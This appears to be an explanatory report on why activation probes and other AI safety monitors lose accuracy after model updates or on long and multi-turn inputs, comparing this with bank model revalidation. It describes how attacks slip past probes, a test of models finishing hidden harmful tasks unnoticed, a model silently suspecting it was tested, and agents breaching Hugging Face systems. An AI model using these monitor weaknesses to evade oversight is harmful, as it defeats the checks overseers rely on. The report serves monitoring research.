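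The easiest repair for a shift is to reset the probe's threshold. The company runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1 per cent of them reach. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't undo a rotation, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks prompts.

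The stored prompts must also be harmless and resemble current harmless traffic. If high-scoring harmful prompts make up 1 per cent of the collection, they can fill the whole top 1 per cent of scores, and the new threshold rises to their level. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the reset monitor caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. Probes needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111 without labels. These were 51 cases for the privacy monitor, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so realignment depended on matching each prompt's new activation with its old one.

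The standard for success was lenient: a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. The best realigned privacy probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the best probes for harmful requests slightly exceeded their original 0.951.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied the same kind of drift in more detail in much smaller models. When three models were trained further, probes fitted to the earlier versions fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different seeds, in all six pairs tested. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations restored the probes in all nine cases.

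Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing some directions, with a correction of rank 16 to 64. So the rotation in the two-number example simplifies drift, and a repair that allows only rotations may be too weak.

Realignment that restores a probe's ranking can still leave its threshold wrong. When Shire and Kim realigned probes with a ridge map (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With rotations alone, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. The ridge map probably missed so often because regression pulls extreme values towards the average, and a 1 per cent threshold depends entirely on extreme scores. A company that realigns a probe should therefore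 also reset its threshold.

Fitting the map requires paired activations from the old and new models, so the company must keep the old model or save its activations. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so an unrestricted affine map between versions needs at least 4,097 pairs to have a unique solution. Pairing is simpler when both versions split the prompts into tokens the same way.

The choice of prompts used to fit the map also matters, because the map minimises its error over all directions and the probe depends on only one. If harmful requests differ from the rest along a direction that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variation in ordinary text, a map fitted to that text could reproduce the other 99.9 per cent and still lose all the information the probe uses. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested transfer between six models using unlabelled neutral text and concluded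 that better alignment between activations does not guarantee better probe transfer.

Realignment can hide changes in a model's behavior from monitors meant to detect that behavior, because the map predicts the old model's activation for the same prompt. Suppose the old model answered a question honestly and fine-tuning taught the new one to lie. The map would then be fitted to turn the new model's lying activation into the old model's honest one, and a lie detector applied after the map would classify the reply as honest. Duan's four monitors avoid this problem because their labels describe the prompt, which an update can't change.

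A company that kept its labelled prompts can often repair such a monitor more simply than by realignment. It can run the prompts through the updated model and train a new probe with the old labels, which takes about as much computing as realignment. Realignment is mainly useful when the original labels have been lost, privacy rules prevent their reuse, or a company buys a probe from someone who won't share the training data.

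Neither repair works if the update has removed the signal. Dingeto found a clear case in a small model that was trained to make its activations resemble reconstructions produced from written explanations of those activations. The model predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes could no longer recover facts that probes could recover before the training. The reconstructions had left out those facts, so training the activations to match them removed the facts from the activations.

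Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove a signal that training no longer reinforces. Dingeto trained the language model Pythia-160M to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued with normal language training. Newly trained probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 before the normal training, about 0.84 after 250 steps of it and 0.80 after 2,000. Probes on a comparison model without the special training scored about 0.78. Applying the special training at every tenth step preserved much more of the signal.

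Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes in a larger model that read which task a prompt had assigned to a name. Over a run of reinforcement learning, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining thus recovered about half of the loss, the part due to drift, and the rest was no longer available to a linear probe. This is far below the 98 per cent recovery in Duan's study, which didn't test reinforcement learning.

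### Probes built on distances to shared examples

Another approach tries to make the probe less sensitive to drift from the start. Instead of reading an activation directly, an anchored probe reads how far it is from the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For anchor a_i, Bakker and Louizos use the angle

r_i(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(a_i) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_i)‖) )

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe learns from that list. Since the length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the activations, the same probe can run on models of different sizes.

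The idea works perfectly for a pure rotation. If the update turns every activation by 90 degrees and the company recomputes the anchors' activations with the new model, all the angles stay the same. A shift can change the angles, because they are measured from the origin. In the two-number example, anchors at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are 180 degrees apart. Shifting the first number by −3 moves them to (−1, 0) and (−5, 0), and the angle between them becomes zero.

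Bakker and Louizos tested anchored probes after refusal training with LoRA and QLoRA. One version used a single layer at a time, and the other joined the activations of six layers before computing the angles. The table gives the range of average changes in AUC over four updates of each model:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
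| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The six-layer version held up far better than the ordinary probes, but it differs from them both in using anchors and in reading six layers instead of one. On the larger model, anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary ones in every update. This suggests that joining the layers accounts for much of the benefit. Comparing the six-layer version with an ordinary probe trained on all six layers together would show how much the anchors add.

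The rotation argument doesn't explain the results either. The figures in the table come from anchors whose activations were computed once, with the original model. Under a pure rotation, these old anchors would give the wrong angles, and recomputing them should help. But recomputing them made little difference to the six-layer probes in some cases and made them worse in others. After the longer QLoRA update of the 3-billion-weight model, for example, the loss grew from 0.033 to 0.058.

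A company can also transfer anchored probes to a different model without new labels, and only needs to run the anchors through that model. In predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, anchored probes trained on other models reached an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for those trained on the model itself. But on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the transferred probes scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The signal was present in GPT-OSS-20B, but distances to the anchors didn't have the same meaning as in the other models. Without labelled examples from the new model, a company could not have detected that the transfer had failed.

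The anchors also have to cover the kinds of input the monitor will receive. Bakker and Louizos found that real conversations were further than curated prompts from anchors taken from a curated dataset, and that transfer from curated data to real conversations was weaker. An anchored probe still needs a threshold, and in their tests, moving a probe between models reduced recall at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUC.

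### Detecting drift without labels

Since nobody can label every request after every update, researchers have looked for measures that compare the old and new activations directly. The most common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the old and new activations for the same prompts, with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's average. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

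where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the prompts are arranged in the same way relative to one another, apart from rotation, shift and overall scale.

That exception is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on a frozen probe. In the two-number example, CKA is exactly 1 after both the 90-degree rotation that reduces the probe to chance accuracy and the shift that cuts recall to 16 per cent. Si and Qin saw a milder form of this in their image network, where CKA stayed much steadier than the individual activations as the network learned new tasks.

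CKA can also miss the loss of a signal, because directions with large variation dominate it. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and a safety probe reads the second. If an update replaces the second number with unrelated noise of the same variance, then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

The probe is now useless, and no map or retraining can restore it.

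In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) proposed a measure that gives less weight to the dominant directions. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in the old model and again in the new one, then takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Drift is 1 minus that correlation. Across 23 pairs of base and chat models, average drift was 25.1 per cent by this measure and 12.9 per cent by CKA. The gap was widest in the Llama family, where the figures were 34.0 and 6.5 per cent.

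The two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't necessarily indicate a better measure. When Raju added increasing noise to models, both measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. But the distance measure crossed a 5 per cent alarm level earlier than CKA in 19 of 26 models, and never later.

A third measure, Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains between the old and new activations after one set is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. It gave false alarms in 44 per cent of cases where accuracy had hardly changed, compared with 7.3 per cent for the other two measures.

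None of the three measures detects a pure rotation. Procrustes distance is designed to disregard rotations. The drift score compares distances between whole activations, which stay the same when every activation is rotated together. Raju describes the new approach as sensitive to rotations, but that applies to a version that splits the activation's numbers into two halves. These measures can show that a model has changed, but a low reading does not guarantee that a particular probe still works.

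A more direct check looks at the probe's own scores. Shire and Kim compared the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after an update. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the share above the threshold T is

false-alarm rate ≈ 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

If a probe's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of prompts. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4 per cent. Estimating this rate from the mean and standard deviation uses all the stored scores, while counting prompts above the threshold relies on about ten in a thousand when the rate is 1 per cent.

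Across every second layer of the first-phase models, this check flagged 92 per cent of the damaged cases, in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90 per cent of the harmless ones. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2 per cent of the damaged cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged more of the damaged cases, but also almost half of the harmless ones.

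The check can miss a rotation if the harmless scores keep the same mean and spread. Comparing each prompt's old and new scores would help detect it. In the two-number example, the correlation between a harmless request's old and new scores is 1 after a shift, 0.5 after the 60-degree rotation and 0 after the 90-degree one. But a company can't use harmless prompts to measure how many harmful ones the updated monitor still catches. For that, it has to keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and run them through every new version at the threshold it actually uses.

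## Google's misuse probes on inputs unlike their training data

An activation monitor can also fail when nobody has updated the model, because users keep sending new kinds of input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They built probes that read the activations of one fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the misuse probes in Google's public Gemini products.

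A second language model could check every request instead, but this might double the cost of serving users. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it reuses activations Gemini has already computed. Detecting misuse is hard because legitimate security work resembles an attack. For example, a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach happened uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning another breach.

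The training set had 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, but developers also give Gemini whole code repositories. To imitate this, the team combined harmful and harmless requests with large amounts of related code. The harmless prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe computes a score for every token, but the company needs one decision for the whole prompt. If s_j is the score of token j and the prompt has n tokens, the main ways of combining the scores are:

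mean = (1/n) Σ_j s_j

attention = Σ_j a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

maximum = max_j s_j

rolling window = the highest attention-weighted average over any 10 neighbouring tokens

For the attention rule, the probe learns to compute a second number, u_j, from each activation and gives more weight to tokens with a high u_j. Google's attention and maximum probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. They then apply their rule in several parallel calculations called heads, usually ten, each with different learned weights, and add up the results.

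Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a combined score above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (50 × 5 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is

(50 × 5 − 899,950 × 1) / 900,000 = −0.9997

A harmless prompt of any length scores −1. In practice, the mean scores of two harmless prompts would differ by much more than 0.0003, so the mean would not reveal the request. Each harmful token would need a score of about 18,000 to bring the mean up to 0.

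Attention helps, but not enough in the long prompt. If u is 5 higher for harmful tokens, each gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary token. The 50 harmful tokens then have 99 per cent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.8 per cent in the long one, where the combined score is −0.95. The maximum score is 5 in both prompts.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a long prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. If one ordinary token in a million scores above 0, and these errors are independent, the probe wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent of those with 900,000. A rolling window reduces this risk by averaging neighbouring scores. In a window of ten tokens, one stray score of 5 and nine scores of −1 have a plain average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens that each score 5 still average 5. The window helps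 less if the stray token also has a large attention weight.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The measured error rates, in per cent, follow the same pattern:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
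| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, switched to maximum after training | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

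The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed most long ones. The rolling-window probe missed only 3.0 per cent of long attacks without any training on long inputs. The team selected it for further experiments after comparing the designs on the test data, so its miss rate may be slightly higher on untested kinds of input.

Training on long inputs worked just as well. The ordinary attention rule then missed 1.3 per cent of long attacks, so it can handle a million tokens if the probe learns large enough differences in u. In the example above, a difference of 8.2 instead of 5 would bring the long prompt's score up to 0. But training cost 22 times as much, which matters to a team that wants to try many designs. The main reason is that the activations don't fit in memory. If each activation had 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, a single prompt of 900,000 tokens would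 take up 7.2 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues also ran an automated search in which a language model wrote and revised about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones used a form of the maximum rule.

The maximum rule caught nearly every long attack, but the version with 20 heads flagged 82 per cent of harmless long inputs, compared with 8 per cent for the version with 10 heads. Results for this family varied widely between random seeds, so the number of heads may not explain the whole gap. The thresholds probably increased the false alarms, because the team set them using only short prompts and the highest score in a prompt tends to rise with its length. A separate threshold for long prompts might remove many false alarms, but it's hard to tell how many because the study reports error rates at only one threshold per probe and gives no AUCs for long inputs.

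The selected probe still missed 26 per cent of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The moving-average probe missed 5 per cent, but it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly detecting the subject. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more examples might help. The test was also small. The false-alarm rates are all consistent with a set of 61 harmless conversations, in which one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

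None of the classifiers, whether probes or language models, reliably caught requests that people had deliberately disguised.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A company can let the probe decide the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. This arrangement, called a cascade, uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- at or below t₀, the request goes through
- between t₀ and t₁, the language model decides
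- at or above t₁, the probe flags the request

With the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best cascade passed about 8 per cent of requests to Flash (about 3 per cent according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error overlap, and the team chose the best operating point from the test results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

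A cascade corrects the probe's mistakes only when the probe is uncertain. In the example with 50 harmful tokens, the mean probe gives the long attack a score of −0.9997, almost the same as a harmless prompt. If t₀ is −0.5, the cascade lets the attack through without sending it to the language model. If t₀ is low enough to catch the attack, nearly every harmless prompt also goes to the language model, and the savings disappear. The probe therefore has to work on long inputs before a cascade can help with them.

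The language model may also fail on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 versions of guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. When they surrounded a harmful passage with neutral text from Wikipedia, the models caught 76 per cent of harmful passages at 256 words but only 25 per cent at about 33,000 words. When they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, the share caught fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, so most of the loss came from diluting the harmful text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better in Google's study, missing 6 per cent of attacks in far longer prompts, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 per cent. A company that chooses a cheap model as its second stage should test it at the lengths its users send.

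### Is the signal missing or badly combined?

A probe can miss a harmful prompt because the activations no longer show the harm in the way it learned, or because the combining rule hides high token scores. For long inputs, Google's results point strongly to the combining rule. The moving-average probe is trained in exactly the same way as the mean probe. At test time it keeps a running average,

m_j = ½ s_j + ½ m_{j−1}

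and uses the highest value of m_j in the prompt. This change cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent. It raised false alarms on long inputs from 0.5 to 13.6 per cent, but a probe that catches 98 per cent of attacks and flags 14 per cent of harmless inputs is clearly distinguishing between them. The harmful tokens must already have had high scores, which the mean had hidden.

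The way language models process text also supports this explanation. In Gemini, as in most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. If a harmful request comes before 900,000 tokens of code, the request's activations are the same as they would be without the code. A request that comes after the code may have different activations. Kramár and colleagues put requests in both positions but reported a single miss rate, so their figures don't show whether position mattered.

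Dilution can also happen inside the network. In six guard models, Chen and colleagues measured the attention weights from the last token, where the model gives its verdict, to the harmful passage. The total weight fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the neutral text grew. Multiplying these weights by eight in a small set of attention heads raised the detection rate for harmful passages by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in random heads had almost no effect. This dilution could affect a probe that reads only the last token, but a probe that scores every token can still use the activations at the harmful passage.

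Some evidence suggests that a frozen probe can stay useful when the content of the input changes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list that paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by distracting text, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. They used a probe on the last token to predict the correct action, and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error. On the original kind of prompt, this method detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.12 in AUC across six models. When they changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of distraction, the average advantage was 0.10, and it was positive in all six models under each change. When they made two changes at once, it was positive in five of the six.

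These probes read a single position, so they needed no combining rule. The result is the probe's advantage over the confidence measure, though, and that can stay the same while both methods get worse. If the probe's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.70 and the confidence measure's from 0.75 to 0.60, the difference would still be 0.10. The task was also artificial, with one-word answers, and the models were fairly small open ones.

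Probes for malicious prompts lose much more performance when the prompts come from a new source. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on 29 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.998 on new prompts from the same datasets, but between 0.81 and 0.92 on a dataset left out of training. This range covers five probe designs, including attention and maximum, so a better combining rule doesn't solve the problem.

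Changing the activations a probe reads helps somewhat. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message. They discarded the instruction after reading the activations, so the model's reply stayed the same. For probes that combine many positions, such instructions improved detection on unseen datasets in 110 of 120 combinations. Average gains for each model and design ranged from 0.004 to 0.045 in AUC. The gains appeared with the mean, attention and maximum rules, which suggests that the instructions improved the activations themselves. Naming the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming them "malicious" and "benign".

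David and Fomin offer an explanation for one of the three models, Gemma-4-12B. Without the instruction, the activations for malicious prompts differed from those for harmless ones in a direction that depended on the prompts' source, and a probe trained on some sources had an AUC of 0.74 on another. Adding the instruction aligned these directions and raised the AUC to 0.93. So the activations without the instruction contained information about malicious prompts, but no single direction worked well for all of them.

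A probe can also learn the wrong direction when a better one exists. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B write programs and then judge whether each was correct. A probe predicted whether the model's verdict was right. Its AUC was 0.76 for programs in the language it was trained on and 0.67 for programs in another language. When it was trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on another, its AUC was 0.48, and swapping the two collections gave 0.52. Neither result is better than guessing.

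Campos and colleagues then searched for six directions in the model's activations that control its verdict, so that copying their values from one input to another also transfers the answer. A probe limited to these directions had an AUC of 0.73 in a new programming language. The activations therefore still contained useful information in the new language, and the ordinary probe had relied partly on differences specific to the training language. The six directions gave no reliable advantage in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or across collections of problems.

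Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better across collections. A probe trained on algorithm puzzles had an AUC of 0.66 on practical programming tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on those tasks. But much of this performance came from detecting hard problems. In tests within one programming language, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the finished program. Across languages, every method was weak at telling correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. A misuse probe could transfer in the same superficial way, by detecting that a conversation is about security but not what the user wants.

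### Representations that change during a conversation

No combining rule can help if a conversation reverses the scores of the tokens that matter. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in Google's Gemma 3 27B and described them in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, reading the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, they measured

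margin = Σ_q [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

Suppose the probe gives the true answer to a question a score of 2 and the false answer a score of −2, so the margin is 4. If the scores change to −1 and 1 after a conversation, the margin is −2, and the probe classifies the false answer as true.

A probe like this might detect only which answer the model is inclined to give. To guard against that, the team included training examples in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers on purpose. They then replayed finished conversations to the model, including one in which the assistant discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. When two copies of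 a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin changed sign depending on whose turn it was.

This is an input shift, not representational drift, because the earlier conversation is part of the input.

The model's answers changed along with the probe's scores. Gemma answered 78 per cent of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none of them after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. This is a problem for lie detection, because the probe would classify the model's false claims as true just when the model had started making them. Training on opposite-day examples hadn't prevented this, so training on one unusual situation may not protect a probe in another.

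The effect was much weaker after science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request. It was also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight version. Larger models might be more affected, though three sizes of one model are weak evidence. The team tested only a few conversations. Questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answers, which is one reason the chakra conversation is more convincing. The team also couldn't establish whether the model uses this direction when it chooses an answer.

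Nobody has shown that a direction for harmful requests reverses in the same way. Researchers could look for this in Google's multi-turn tests by taking a conversation that the probe missed and comparing the token scores of its final, openly malicious message with those of the same message sent alone. Lower scores within the conversation would mean that the earlier turns had changed the representation. If the scores were equally high, the rule for combining them would be the more likely cause of the miss.

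## How banks and AI laboratories recheck models after a change

Google could study the attacks its probe missed only because its team had built the test set and knew which conversations were attacks. A bank routinely learns whether its borrowers repay or default, so within a year or so it can compare its forecasts with what happened. Bank supervisors base much of their guidance on that comparison. AI laboratories also recheck their monitors, but usually without knowing how much harm the monitors missed.

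### What bank supervisors expect

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter in which the Federal Reserve told banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

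The agencies aim the new guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they don't strictly require anything. They state that ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They describe three kinds of check:

- conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense
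- outcomes analysis: whether the model's outputs match what later happened
- ongoing monitoring: whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change

For the first check, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical when nobody can judge a model from theory.

The agencies set no fixed date for revalidation. The timing depends on the model's purpose, the data available, and how often and how much the bank changes the model. The Bank of England is firmer and expects people independent of the developers to revalidate models periodically. This expectation is in SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

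The US agencies also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. But they exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. If a bank used a language model to turn news into numbers and a regression to turn the numbers into a forecast, as Chen, Didisheim and colleagues did, the guidance would cover the regression but apparently not the language model.

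### One credit model through the cycle

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default within 12 months. Before approving it, validators question its design and test it on borrowers from a later period than the training data. The bank then makes 10,000 loans, and the model forecasts that 2 per cent of them, or 200, will default.

In the first months there are few outcomes to check, so the bank watches the inputs and early signs such as missed payments. After a year, 290 borrowers have defaulted. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

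√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

and the forecast would be more than six standard deviations too low. Defaults rise together in a recession, so the real margin of error is wider, but the bank would certainly investigate.

The bank's next step depends on the AUC. If the AUC is still 0.80, the model ranks borrowers as well as before and only the level of its forecasts is wrong. The bank can recalibrate the model by multiplying every borrower's odds of default by about 1.5, which raises a forecast of 10 per cent to about 14. If the AUC has fallen to 0.65, either the relation between inputs and default has changed or the new borrowers are harder to tell apart. Recalibration can't repair the ranking, so the bank would probably redevelop the model and validate the new version before using it. In the meantime it might apply an overlay, a manual correction such as adding one percentage point to every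 forecast.

In this cycle, banks test forecasts much more thoroughly than explanations. Recalibration leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged, so an explanation of that ranking still holds. Redevelopment produces new weights, and Kumar and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change which inputs seem to matter. If validators relied on an interpretability measure when they approved the old model, they need to recompute it for the new one, preferably with several seeds.

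### Activation monitors in production

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an activation monitor that screens all of Fable's traffic. The two products are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. A probe reads the model's activations and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests.

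As in Google's cascade, the second stage never sees what the probe misses, so

recall of the system = recall of the probe × recall of the classifier on what the probe passes to it

If the probe catches 98 per cent of attacks and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those, the system catches 93 per cent. If an update cuts the probe's recall to 60 per cent, the system catches 57 per cent, and even a perfect classifier could raise that only to 60. The probe only has to recognise a broad subject, which probably helps it stay accurate after an update. In Duan's study, the monitor that looked for fine details, such as personal information, lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning.

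Anthropic based this design on its earlier research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was meant to protect. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. Attacks succeeded against the probe almost as rarely as against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

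The probe's training labels came from another classifier, so the probe is easy to retrain after an update, but it also learns that classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels a new kind of attack as ordinary programming, the probe learns to do the same, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

Anthropic revised the safeguards for Fable 5.1. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and the company kept adding attacks from its automated testers to the training data. The card's account of these safeguards doesn't give the old probe's accuracy on the new model's activations, a figure that Duan and Shire and Kim measured on small open models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly a frontier model's probe loses accuracy as the model changes.

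Another kind of monitor turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

h → description → ĥ

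Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

After an update, the company can measure the distance between h and ĥ on the new model without any labels. A jump in that distance would show that the translator no longer fits. A small distance is weaker evidence that the translator still works, because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could keep using a phrase as a code for an activation after that activation's meaning has changed.

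Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and a monitor that checks only written reasoning misses the unwritten steps.

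Google's misuse probes also informed the safeguards in its public products. The monitor that OpenAI has described publicly reads written reasoning instead. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor wasn't running on those agents. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched OpenAI's report and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found no mention of activations in either. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Unless somebody had saved the activations, nobody could test afterward whether a probe would have detected the attack.

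### A recheck in which both sides changed

The clearest published example of a recheck at Anthropic concerns a monitor that reads transcripts rather than activations. The company uses a test called LinuxArena to measure how often a model can complete a hidden harmful task without the monitor noticing. Between April and September 2026 it replaced both the model and the monitor:

| Model tested | Monitor | Undetected, thinking off | Undetected, thinking on |
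|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place when it was deployed. It is reasonable to compare each model and its monitor as a pair, because in practice the current monitor has to keep up with the current model. But the figures only partly support the conclusion, since with thinking off, the undetected share rose by almost half despite the stronger monitor.

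A bank would want somebody independent to challenge that judgement. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They had the expertise that bank supervisors ask for, but less access than a bank's own validators normally have. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

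### Three versions in five months

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and the card for Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later, on 1 September. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At that pace, the bank in the example would replace its credit model four times before the first loans reached their 12-month outcome, so it would have complete outcomes only for retired models.

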